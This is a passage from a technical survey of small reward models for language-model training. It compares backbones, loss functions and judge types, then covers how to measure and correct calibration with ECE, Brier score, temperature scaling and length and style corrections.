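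They trained each backbone both with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs and with regression. In regression, the model learns to predict annotators' numerical ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and the reward is a weighted sum of those predictions. The table compares the Llama model in each size group with the group's best model, by RewardBench score.

| Size group | Llama model | Bradley–Terry: Llama | Bradley–Terry: best | Regression: Llama | Regression: best |
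|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) | 67.8 | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) |
| 3B to 6B | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.9 | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 77.7 | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) |
| Over 6B | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 83.2 | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) |

The best alternative beats the Llama model by 3 to 14 points. Part of the largest gap comes from size, since Gemma 2 2B has 2.6B parameters and Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2B. But the two 3B models are almost equal in size and still 13.6 points apart with the Bradley–Terry loss.

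Regression gave higher scores than Bradley–Terry training on nearly every backbone. Ahrabian and colleagues saw more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss, so regression is worth trying when a dataset is small and includes ratings. But the weighted sum that regression produces is not on the Bradley–Terry scale, so applying the logistic function to a difference in rewards doesn't give a meaningful probability without further fitting.

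Ahrabian and colleagues also tested which stage of a language model's training produces the best backbone. They used Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers published intermediate versions. With regression, the pretrained Llama model scored 72.9, and the version after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, scored 84.2. The score then fell to 81.6 after training on preferences and to 80.2 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

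Fine-tuning helps a lot, but it is less certain that later training stages do harm. The evidence of harm comes mainly from one family of models, and Meta's fully trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 83.2, only a point below the fine-tuned Tulu version. With the Bradley–Terry loss, Meta's model scored higher, 68.7 to 62.1.

Published scores on general benchmarks can narrow the choice of backbone. Many of the 33 benchmarks in the study correlated above 0.8 with reward-model accuracy, but none reliably identified the few best backbones. A formula combining two coding tests, a safety test, an instruction-following test and the parameter count did better. Its overlap with the true top five to ten backbones was 18% higher on average than that of the best single benchmark.

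The ranking of backbones also depends on the training data. Qwen2.5 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B in this study with both loss functions. But when both were trained on Skywork's much larger dataset, Llama led by 4.7 points on RewardBench and by ten on the average of seven benchmarks. Even Gemma 3 1B, with about a seventh of the parameters, averaged slightly higher than Qwen2.5 7B when trained on the Skywork data (76.3 against 75.4). A ranking from a small dataset is therefore weak evidence about which backbone will do best on a large one.

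### Why Llama 3.1 8B beats Qwen3 8B

Skywork trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on the same preference pairs. The Llama model's lead is largest in checking explicit rules and in rejecting wrong answers that have an attractive style. On RewardBench 2, it leads by 17.1 points on precise instruction following but only 0.6 on math. On RM-Bench, it leads by 16.4 points when the wrong answer has the richer style and by 5.1 when the correct answer does.

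A general advantage of the Llama family is unlikely to be the reason, because on the same data Llama 3.2 3B averages slightly less than Qwen3 4B, about what their sizes would suggest. The amount of pretraining text is also a doubtful explanation. Ahrabian and colleagues list 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 7B, which still scored far lower on Skywork's data.

Several other explanations are plausible but untested:

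- The content of the pretraining text may differ in ways that matter for judging answers.
- Qwen3's developers trained it to write out long reasoning before answering. If later training stages make a backbone worse, as they seemed to in Tulu 3, this could have lowered its score. Training a reward model on an earlier version of Qwen3 8B would test the idea.
- Liu and colleagues used one learning rate for all their final models, and it may have suited Llama better. A separate search for each backbone would show whether it did.
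- The dataset may fit Llama 3.1 8B unusually well, because the team trained a preliminary reward model on that backbone while studying the data. But Gemma 2 9B, from a different family, reached 82.8 on the same pairs, so the data doesn't suit Llama alone.

### Encoders of 400 million parameters or fewer

Pan trained ModernBERT encoders to choose between two responses by filling in a missing word. Pan had first tried adding a classification layer to the encoder and labelling every token as part of a good or bad response, but both worked less well.

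Pan also froze the network's lower layers to preserve what they had learned about language in general. DoRA, which separates each weight matrix into magnitudes and directions and adjusts the directions through a small number of added parameters, gave the best results on reasoning tasks. Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, and used RewardBench to compare them with a single encoder trained on all three and with a 70B reward model.

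| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three 150M specialists | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Three 400M specialists | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One 400M model for all three | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The 400M reasoning specialist matches the 70B model on reasoning, but the comparison favors the encoder because it reads both responses together, while the 70B model scores each one separately. The specialists' overall score also assumes that the user knows each prompt's type. Averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good general model, and the single encoder trained on all three tasks did worse than even the 150M specialists.

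The 400M specialists are weakest at chat. Pan suggests that encoders lack the conversational training most open language models have had, and that good public preference pairs for conversation are scarce. One pass of fine-tuning on conversations raised the chat score from 78.8 to 83.9, which supports the first explanation, but the score is still almost six points below the 70B model's.

On the harder RewardBench 2, an older 435M encoder from the OpenAssistant project scores 32.0 overall, not far above guessing, according to the model card *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*. The card describes a 184M encoder that beats the older one by 10 points on comparisons like those in its own training data, but its developer warns that this skill does not transfer to other kinds of prompt.

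Skywork's Qwen3 0.6B model scores nearly twice as high as the 435M encoder with about 40% more parameters. Skywork's training data was also far larger and better, so the gap does not prove that the encoder architecture is worse. A fair test would train an encoder and a left-to-right model of equal size on the same pairs.

### A scalar head or a written judgment

The simplest generative reward model is a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, which requires no preference data. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen3 at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, with and without written reasoning before the verdict, and presented every pair in both orders. The table gives the average over RewardBench's four categories, next to Skywork's scalar models on the same backbones.

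| Backbone | Judge without reasoning | Judge with reasoning | Skywork scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.9 | 62.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67.6 | 77.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 79.1 | 89.7 | 93.4 |

Reasoning raises the judge's score by about ten points at every size. The scalar model's lead over the reasoning judge shrinks from 23 points at 0.6B to 4 at 4B. At 0.6B, even the reasoning judge scores below 50%, the level of random guessing, on safety and on the harder chat questions.

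Reasoning required 1.3 to 4.3 times as many operations as a direct verdict, depending on the model and category. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt required 7 to 10 times as many and added only 4.5 points at 4B. The operation counts understate the delay from reasoning, because a model writes its reasoning one token at a time but reads a prompt in parallel.

Safety was an exception to the advantage of reasoning. When Jayarao and colleagues gave the 4B judge detailed criteria for a correct refusal, it scored 95.3% without reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning but no criteria. A developer can change such criteria in minutes, but would need new training data to make the same change to a scalar model.

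Written judgments also depend on the order of the responses. Swapping them changed the 4B judge's verdict in about 17% of cases without reasoning and 9% with it. A scalar model that scores each response separately doesn't have this problem.

#### Training a model to judge

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models to write better judgments. The judge first classifies the prompt as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning problem, it generates its own solution and compares the responses with it. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria and evaluates the responses against them. In one example about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy a weight of 40% and marked down a response that listed symptoms not typical of the disease.

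The models first learned to imitate about 8,700 judgments written by stronger language models. They were then trained on preference pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for choosing the response labelled as better and −1 otherwise.

The average score on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB rose from 73.9 at 7B to 77.8 at 14B and 81.2 at 32B. The relative improvement over the untrained models also grew with size. In a separate test at 32B, a model trained on the same data to give only the answer averaged 77.4, which is 3.8 points below the full method.

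At smaller sizes, the scalar head still had the advantage. Chen and colleagues list an average of 77.5 for Skywork's 2024 scalar model on Llama 3.1 8B, 3.6 points above the 7B judge. At larger sizes the judge did better, with the 32B judge averaging 81.2 against 73.8 for Skywork's 27B scalar model. The backbones differ within each comparison, so these results are only a rough guide to the size at which written reasoning starts to help.

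Training data can also outweigh this difference. Skywork's newer Qwen3 1.7B scalar model, trained on 26 million pairs, averages 82.4 on the same three benchmarks, slightly more than the 32B judge. However, by early 2026 at least one trained 4B judge had caught up with Skywork's 4B scalar model on RewardBench 2, so the model size needed for useful written judgments has probably fallen since RM-R1.

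#### Working backwards from the response

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called FLIP for small models that judge poorly. The model is given only the response and predicts the instruction that produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the predicted and real instructions, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted words that are in the real instruction with the share of the real instruction's words that are in the prediction.

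Suppose the instruction is "Why is the sky blue?" and the model, after reading a response, guesses "Explain why the sky is blue". The guess contains all five words of the instruction and one extra, so the reward is 0.91. For a response about salt in seawater, the guess might be "Explain why the sea is salty", with a reward of 0.55. But a response that wrongly claims the sky is blue because it reflects the sea would probably lead to the same guess as the correct explanation, and so also earn 0.91.

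Wang and colleagues' results fit this example. They tested 13 models from 270M to 8B parameters on four categories of RewardBench 2. They left out Safety, where the right response is often a refusal, and Ties, where responses are too short to reveal the instruction. The table shows the scores with Qwen3 0.6B as the backbone.

| Category | Best prompted judge | FLIP | Skywork scalar model |
|---|---|---|---|
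| Focus | 22.6 | 65.7 | 79.4 |
| Factuality | 16.6 | 28.4 | 58.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 16.1 | 24.6 | 40.0 |
| Math | 21.1 | 26.3 | 71.6 |

FLIP is good at detecting responses that miss the point, but it scores close to the 25% expected from guessing in the other three categories. Increasing the backbone from 0.6B to 8B raises the average over the four categories only from 36.3 to 39.7. Wang and colleagues report that FLIP beats prompted judges by 79.6% on average, but many of those judges scored below chance. A 512-token limit may also have lowered the scores of judges that reason at length.

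FLIP has the advantage of needing no preference data, so Wang and colleagues left trained reward models out of their main comparison. A response can raise its reward by repeating the question, but in their tests FLIP remained more accurate than prompted judges even after they inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a wrong response.

#### When a small scalar model is the better choice

A scalar model is usually better below about 4B parameters if good preference data or a suitable released model exists. It is also better when a system has to score many responses quickly, because it reads each response once and generates no text. Its score margins directly give a preference probability, which a developer can check for calibration. A model that writes its judgments makes more sense when there are no preference pairs, when the criteria change often, or when the task involves hard reasoning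 and the budget allows a model of 4B or more.

### A short decision procedure

1. Have people label about 400 pairs from the intended task, and keep them for testing only. At 80% accuracy, a test of this size has a standard error of 2 points, so it can reveal large differences between models but not small ones.
2. Test the released reward models that fit the memory and speed limits, starting with the smallest. Stop if one is accurate enough.
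3. If none is, fine-tune the best of them on checked pairs from the task. Starting from an existing reward model can also improve uncertainty estimates.
4. If a new model is necessary, choose two or three fine-tuned chat models from different families. Train each on the same sample of pairs, with its own search for a learning rate, and compare them on the test pairs. For RLHF, include a backbone from the same lineage as the policy, because Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch can make the trained policy much worse.
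5. If accuracy is still too low, compare the cost of checking more labels with that of moving up one size. Don't add unchecked pairs in bulk.
6. Consider an encoder only for a narrow task in which the system compares two responses at a time and memory is very limited.

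## Measuring and correcting a reward model's calibration

A test set of 400 labelled pairs can separate reward models that differ clearly in accuracy, but it is too small to measure calibration well. Calibration needs a separate average at each level of confidence, and each of these rests on far fewer pairs than the single average used for accuracy. A reasonable plan is to use 1,000 to 2,000 pairs for testing and several hundred separate pairs for fitting a correction. The labels should come from the kind of annotator whose choices the reward model has to predict.

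### Drawing a reliability diagram

1. Score both responses in each held-out pair, and subtract one reward from the other to get the margin m.
2. Turn the margin into a probability, p = σ(m).
3. Enter each pair twice, once in each order. If one order has probability p and label 1, meaning that the annotator preferred the first response, the other has probability 1 − p and label 0.
4. Sort the entries into bins by predicted probability, for example ten bins that are each 0.1 wide.
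5. For each bin, plot the share of entries with label 1 against the average predicted probability.

The result is a reliability diagram. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.

Step 3 matters because preference datasets usually list the preferred response first. If a developer keeps that order, every label is 1, so the observed frequency is 1 in every bin whatever the model predicts. *RewardUQ* therefore doubles its evaluation set by adding a copy of each pair with the responses swapped. A pair at 0.8 reappears at 0.2, so the diagram looks the same when rotated 180 degrees. An overconfident model produces a curve flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident model produces an S-shaped curve.

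More simply, the developer can enter each pair once, with the higher-scoring response first. The probability, now called the confidence, then lies between 0.5 and 1, and the observed frequency in each bin is the model's accuracy in that bin. Both methods give the same calibration error as long as no bin extends across 0.5.

A bin that straddles 0.5 contains each of its pairs in both orders, so both averages are exactly 0.5 and the gap between them is zero. With 15 equal bins, the middle one runs from 0.467 to 0.533. If all of a reward model's margins were below 0.13, every pair would fall in that bin and the measured calibration error would be zero, even if the model ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. An even number of bins avoids this problem.

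### ECE, Brier score and log loss

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the diagram, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, and n is the total number of pairs. Suppose a reward model produces the following results on 1,000 pairs.

| Pairs | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of pairs × gap |
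|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

The values in the last column add up to an ECE of 0.062. The model is overconfident in every bin, most of all where it is most certain. If the developer had listed the preferred response first and skipped the reversed order, the same calculation would have given about 0.36.

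The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. For simplicity, we assume all pairs in a bin have the same confidence. In the top bin, the 85% of pairs that the model ranks correctly have a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025, and the other 15% have a squared error of 0.95², or 0.9025. The average is 0.1375 for this bin and 0.201 for all 1,000 pairs.

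For a bin with accuracy a and confidence c, the Brier score equals a(1 − a) + (c − a)². The first term would remain even if confidence matched accuracy, and the second comes from miscalibration. In the example, the first term contributes 0.196 and the second 0.005. The log loss, which is also the training loss, averages 0.604.

### What each measure misses

ECE doesn't measure whether a model can tell good responses from bad ones. Suppose a second model ranks the responses in the 1,000 pairs exactly as the first does, but always reports a confidence of 0.703, its overall accuracy. All its pairs fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that binned measures can give a good score to a predictor that just reports the dataset's average.

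The constant model's Brier score is 0.209, worse than the overconfident model's 0.201, because the constant model no longer distinguishes easy pairs from hard ones. Its log loss is also slightly worse, at 0.608.

The Brier score and log loss combine accuracy with calibration, so an improvement in either measure could come from better accuracy, better calibration or both. Even a calibrated model scores above zero on both measures unless the labels are perfectly predictable. Log loss also has no upper limit, so a few mislabelled pairs can dominate the average. One wrong ranking at a confidence of 0.999 has a log loss of 6.9, whereas the squared error used in the Brier score never exceeds 1 for a single pair.

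ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose 100 pairs have a confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 0.80, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.70. In a single bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the errors cancel and the gap is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.75 gives two bins, each with a gap of 0.08.

Narrow bins instead make chance differences look like miscalibration. If the true accuracy in a bin of 40 pairs is 75%, the observed accuracy will typically be off by 5 or 6 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 400 pairs in ten such bins would have an ECE of about 0.055. With 2,000 pairs in the same ten bins, its ECE would be about 0.024.

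In the worked example, with its three large bins, chance would produce an ECE of about 0.019, well below the measured 0.062. The gap of 0.02 in the lowest bin is smaller than its standard error of 0.025, so the evidence of overconfidence comes from the other two bins. A developer can estimate the chance level for any test set by drawing random labels from the model's probabilities, computing the ECE, and repeating this a few hundred times.

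#### An estimate without bins

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bins with cross-validation. The method splits the data into five parts and uses four of them to fit a recalibration function, which estimates the true frequency from the model's confidence. It then applies this function to the fifth part, but only to determine whether the model's confidence is too high or too low. Each pair contributes its confidence minus its label if the estimated frequency is below the confidence, and its label minus its confidence if the estimate is above.

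In the top bin of the example, a function fitted on the other parts would probably indicate that the confidence of 0.95 is too high. Each correctly ranked pair would then contribute −0.05 and each wrongly ranked pair +0.95. With 85% of pairs ranked correctly, the average is 0.10, which matches the gap in the table. If the function instead indicated that the confidence was too low, the average contribution would be negative. Errors in the fit can therefore only lower the estimate, so V-ECE is, in expectation, a lower bound on the true calibration error. A plain binned estimate tends to be too high.

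Berta and colleagues tested the method on 176 two-class classifiers for tabular data, after redrawing the labels from known probabilities so that they knew the true error. V-ECE estimated the absolute gap that ECE measures about as accurately as 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions did. The main difference was that V-ECE and its variants overestimated the true value in 13% to 34% of trials, while most estimators that fit and measure on the same data did so in 69% to 98%. However, those simpler estimators were better at ranking models by calibration error.

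The classifiers were not reward models, but a preference pair is also a two-class problem, so equal-sized bins remain a reasonable default. V-ECE is useful when a developer wants to be sure that miscalibration is real, and it also gives separate totals for overconfidence and underconfidence. If the test set contains each pair in both orders, both copies must be used for fitting or both for measuring, or the labels used for fitting will reveal those used for measuring.

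### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every margin by one positive number, the temperature T, so that p = σ(m/T). A temperature above 1 moves probabilities towards one half, and a temperature below 1 moves them away. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on one set of held-out pairs, then measures calibration on another. Log loss suits this search because it changes smoothly with T, whereas ECE jumps whenever a pair's probability crosses the edge of a bin.

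The table shows the worked example with a temperature of 1.6. Each adjusted confidence is σ(log(p / (1 − p)) / 1.6), where p is the original confidence and log(p / (1 − p)) is the margin.

| Old confidence | Margin | Margin ÷ 1.6 | New confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.253 | 0.563 | 0.58 | 0.017 |
| 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.866 | 0.704 | 0.72 | 0.016 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 1.840 | 0.863 | 0.85 | 0.013 |

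The new ECE is 0.4 × 0.017 + 0.3 × 0.016 + 0.3 × 0.013, or about 0.016. That is a quarter of the original value and below the 0.019 expected from chance alone, so a test of this size could not distinguish the corrected model from a perfectly calibrated one. The log loss falls from 0.604 to 0.577 and the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.196.

A single temperature can't close the gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin. Matching accuracy exactly would take a temperature of 1.26 in the lowest bin, 1.47 in the middle bin and 1.70 in the top bin. At 1.6, the model is slightly underconfident in the lower two bins and still slightly overconfident in the top one.

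Fitting T takes less data than measuring ECE, because all the pairs are used to estimate a single number. The standard error of T is about 0.12 with 1,000 pairs like those in the example, and about 0.2 with 400.

For ordinary classifiers, developers often fit a constant as well, so that p = σ(a·m + b). This variant, called Platt scaling, is wrong for preference pairs unless b is zero. With b = 0.3 and two equal rewards, it would give whichever response came first a 57% chance of being preferred.

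### What a temperature leaves unchanged

Dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so the rewards stay in the same order. Accuracy, best-of-N choices and any other results that depend only on rankings, such as RewardBench and RM-Bench scores, therefore don't change.

Reinforcement learning does use the size of the margins, but there a temperature has the same effect as a setting that developers already tune. As before, training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref:

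E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref, and β is the penalty strength earlier written as λ. The ideal solution, which Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use as the basis for their own method, is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If r/T replaces r, the exponent becomes r/(Tβ). This is exactly the solution for the original rewards with a KL coefficient of Tβ. Dividing the rewards by 1.6 at β = 0.05 thus has the same effect as leaving them alone and raising β to 0.08.

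The equivalence holds even if training doesn't reach the ideal solution, because E[r]/T − β · KL equals (1/T) · (E[r] − Tβ · KL). The factor 1/T scales the whole objective, so it doesn't change which policy is best, though in practice it can change the size of the training steps. If the objective contains another term, such as a separate safety reward, the equivalence holds only if the developer divides that term by T as well.

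A developer who already searches for the best β therefore gains little from recalibrating first. The main benefit is a better starting point for the search: after temperature scaling, a margin of 1 means a 73% preference under any reward model, so a β that worked with one model is more likely to suit the next. GRPO removes this benefit because it rescales the rewards itself, which cancels T.

### Which uses benefit from recalibration

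Recalibration helps when a system acts on the probability itself. An annotation pipeline might accept the reward model's label when its confidence is above 0.9 and send the other pairs to human annotators. In the worked example, the pipeline would accept 300 of the uncorrected model's labels at a stated confidence of 0.95, and 45 of them would be wrong. Temperature scaling lowers their confidence to 0.86, so the pipeline would send those pairs to human annotators.

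Combining reward models is another such use. If one model's margins are typically three times as large as another's, it will dominate their average. Dividing each model's rewards by its own temperature puts them in the same units. This correction can change which response the average ranks higher, although it never changes either model's own ranking.

Park and colleagues studied how overconfidence can make a system stop searching too early. They worked with process reward models, which score a partial solution to a problem, and interpreted the score as the probability p that continuing from there would produce a correct answer. To get at least one correct answer with probability C, a system needs about log(1 − C) / log(1 − p) independent attempts, rounded up. If C = 0.95 and the model estimates p = 0.5, the system makes 5 attempts. If the true p is 0.2, it needs 14, and 5 attempts would include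 a correct answer just 67% of the time. The system must also be able to recognize the correct answer among its attempts.

Too few attempts do more harm than a few too many, so Park and colleagues trained the model to predict low, middle and high estimates of p, and used a low estimate to set the number of attempts. They found temperature scaling inadequate for these models.

Temperature scaling does not help when filtering a dataset by reward. Dividing all rewards by the same number does not change their order across the dataset, and it does not remove the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards.

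### How a fitted temperature can mislead

#### Labels that are cleaner than the annotators

A reward model can look underconfident because the test labels are more reliable than the choices it learned to predict. Suppose individual annotators pick the better of two responses 75% of the time, and the model gives that response a probability of 0.75. If a benchmark records the majority vote of five such annotators voting independently, the label will be the better response about 90% of the time. Measured against the benchmark, the model seems underconfident by about 15 points, even though its probability matches how often individual annotators pick that response.

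A developer who fitted a temperature to the majority labels would get T = 0.5, which doubles every margin. The model would then predict 0.90 for choices that individual annotators make 75% of the time. Labels that experts or programs have verified cause the same problem because they also remove the disagreement that the model learned to represent.

*RewardUQ* trains reward models on datasets such as UltraFeedback, where a language model supplied the preference labels, and measures ECE on RewardBench, whose developers checked its labels. Part of the measured error could come from the difference between the two kinds of label. Checked labels are the right target for a reward model meant to predict whether a response is correct, but testing how well it predicts what a user will choose requires individual users' choices.

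#### A different kind of prompt

A temperature fitted on one distribution can make calibration worse on another. Suppose the temperature of 1.6 came from chat prompts, but on coding prompts, predictions with an original confidence of 0.95 were right 95% of the time. The correction would lower that confidence to 0.86 and create a calibration error of 9 points.

Park and colleagues found that two process reward models tended to overestimate the chance of success, and did so more on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, than on the more familiar MATH500 set. A correction fitted on the easier problems would leave much of the overestimation on AIME in place. It is therefore worth fitting and testing a separate temperature for each major type of prompt, if there are enough labels. A new backbone or model size also needs its own temperature, since calibration error varies with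 size.

#### Errors that cancel between prompts

Good calibration over a whole dataset can hide large calibration errors on some kinds of prompt. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.80 on both history and law questions, but is right 95% of the time on history and 65% on law. With equal numbers of each, the pooled accuracy is 80% and the ECE is zero, even though the confidence is 15 points too low on history and 15 points too high on law. A single temperature can't correct both errors, because it maps the same margin to the same confidence in either category. Computing ECE separately for each category would reveal the problem.

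Balashankar and colleagues looked for differences between individual prompts. They took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, chose 10 random test prompts, and scored 100 responses to each from the starting policy. They plotted each response's reward against its rank among the 100. For most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and how far varied from prompt to prompt.

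Calibrated reward uses a different definition of calibration from the one behind ECE. A response's calibrated reward is the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that it beats, so a response with a higher reward than 83 of 100 others gets 0.83. The plots show that a given difference in reward can mean very different things on different prompts, but a curved plot doesn't prove that the preference probabilities are wrong. Answers to "What is the capital of France?" may be nearly equal in quality except for a few bad ones, while poems may vary widely, and a good reward model should reflect that.

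InfAlign's correction replaces each reward with this share before reinforcement learning. With 100 samples, the estimated share is within 0.14 of the true share with 95% probability. The correction preserves the order of responses to a prompt, so best-of-N choices stay the same apart from ties. It also removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Unlike a temperature, it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, so no choice of β would have the same effect.

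In experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models, the correction gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summarization. It requires generating and scoring 100 extra responses for every training prompt. It also discards information about how much the responses differ, so the best of 100 nearly identical answers gets the same reward as the best of 100 very different ones.

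### Corrections that change the ranking

When a reward model scores the wrong response higher because it is longer or has more formatting, rescaling the margin between the two scores can lower the model's confidence but can't change which response ranks higher. Correcting the ranking requires information beyond the margin.

#### Removing the effect of length

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) treat each reward as the sum of a quality score and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the typical reward at each length by fitting a smooth curve to a set of scored responses, using a regression that gives more weight to responses of similar length. They then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from its reward. The method needs no preference labels or retraining and processes 300,000 responses in 30 seconds on one processor.

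Suppose a 1,800-character response has a reward of 1.5 and a 600-character response has a reward of 1.2. If the curve gives 1.1 for the longer length and 0.6 for the shorter, subtracting these values leaves corrected rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter response ranks higher.

Across 33 Bradley–Terry reward models, the best version of the regression method raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points, though it lowered the scores of five models by up to about a point. A simpler correction, which subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every character, gained a little over 2 points. But the effect of a fixed penalty depends on each model's reward scale, and in another test it had no effect on one model. The regression also reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21.

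Correcting the rewards for length also improved the model trained with them. Huang and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B on those pairs. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.8% with the original rewards, 50.0% with the fixed penalty and 51.4% with the regression. Average response length fell from 2,404 characters with the original rewards to 1,867 with the regression. The fixed penalty achieved 8.2 points of the regression's 9.6-point gain, so most of the improvement in win rate came from controlling length by any reasonable method.

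The method assumes that quality doesn't depend on length. When longer answers are better, as they may be for requests to explain a proof, it removes information about quality. Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only part of the curve in such cases. They fitted the curve on the benchmark's responses, so a developer should fit a new one on responses from the intended task. The correction changes the margins, so the developer has to fit any temperature afterwards.

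#### Using win rates from Chatbot Arena

A reward model can also favor the style of a particular language model. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that several reward models gave unusually high rewards to Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a preference-trained 9B model. Some scored it above models that Chatbot Arena users clearly preferred.

Chatbot Arena publishes an Elo rating for each model, and a difference in ratings implies an expected win rate. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale, where one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. A model rated 60 points below its opponent should win about 41% of comparisons. CHARM uses this in four steps:

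1. Generate responses to 20,000 prompts with the overvalued model and a reference model, GPT-4o-mini, and score them.
2. Find the constant that, when added to all of the overvalued model's rewards, makes its average predicted win rate match the Elo ratings. The constant is negative.
3. Label each pair again with the adjusted rewards.
4. Train the reward model on the new labels for one pass.

The adjustment in step 2 corrects only an average, but training on the corrected labels changes how the reward model scores any response. This training raised the score of Skywork's 2024 model on Llama 3.1 8B from 68.7 to 73.9 on the chat part of RM-Bench and from 69.9 to 71.5 overall. Training it on the same pairs without the adjustment raised the overall score by only 0.1, so almost all of the overall gain came from the corrected labels.

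CHARM helps only where there is a bias to correct. The average gain over five reward models was 0.74 points, but the model with the smallest initial mismatch lost 0.3 points. CHARM may also overcorrect. Before the adjustment, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones, and afterwards 0.6 times as often. Elo ratings also reflect the styles Arena visitors like, so matching them doesn't guarantee a preference for more accurate answers.

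#### Predicting a distribution of ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the scalar head with a rating from 1 to 9. The model reads a prompt and a response, and its ordinary output layer assigns a probability to each of the nine digits. The preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn for one response is higher than a rating drawn for the other. The average rating serves as the reward when a single value is required.

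For example, suppose response A gets ratings of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and response B gets them with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A wins if it gets a 2 and B gets a 1, or if it gets a 3 and B gets a 1 or 2. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57. B wins with probability 0.13, and the two tie with probability 0.30. To draw a reliability diagram, a developer must decide how to count ties. Splitting them evenly raises A's probability of winning to 0.72 and B's to 0.28, so the two add up to 1.

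A second version also uses labels that mark each response as bad, normal or good. Training then pushes the ratings of bad responses towards the range 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6, and good ones towards 7 to 9. This makes a rating mean the same thing across prompts, which pairwise training alone does not do.

On RewardBench, the 32B model's ECE fell from 26.7% for plain Qwen2.5 to 10.6% with ordinal training, and to 5.2% when the quality labels were added. The improvement is large, but accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 90.9%, and the baseline had no reward-model training. A Bradley–Terry model with a fitted temperature would have been a stronger baseline. The test also grouped ratings into the three quality levels, so its ECE is not comparable with one computed from preference pairs.

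For small models, the available comparison measures ranking. On a role-playing test with Qwen2.5 7B, the Bradley–Terry model scored 66.3 overall, the ordinal model 68.1, and the version with quality labels 70.2. A Bradley–Terry model that also used the size of the quality difference scored 67.9, almost the same as the basic ordinal model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra labels, which a developer would have to collect.

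## How calibration changes with parameter count

There is less evidence on how size affects calibration than on how it affects accuracy, and the findings seem to conflict. An early study found that larger reward models are better calibrated. A recent comparison found low calibration error at every size, but its researchers also described the larger models as more overconfident. Most of the conflict comes from two different meanings of "overconfident" and from how each team chose its training settings. When developers tune each model for calibration, size seems to make little difference to average calibration error, though at least one very small model was less reliable when its predictions were far from one half.

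### Early results

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained reward models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters to choose the better of two summaries. They started from small relatives of DeepMind's Gopher language model, gave each a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained the whole network on 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They tested the models on 50,719 more of the Reddit comparisons and on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, which the training data did not include.

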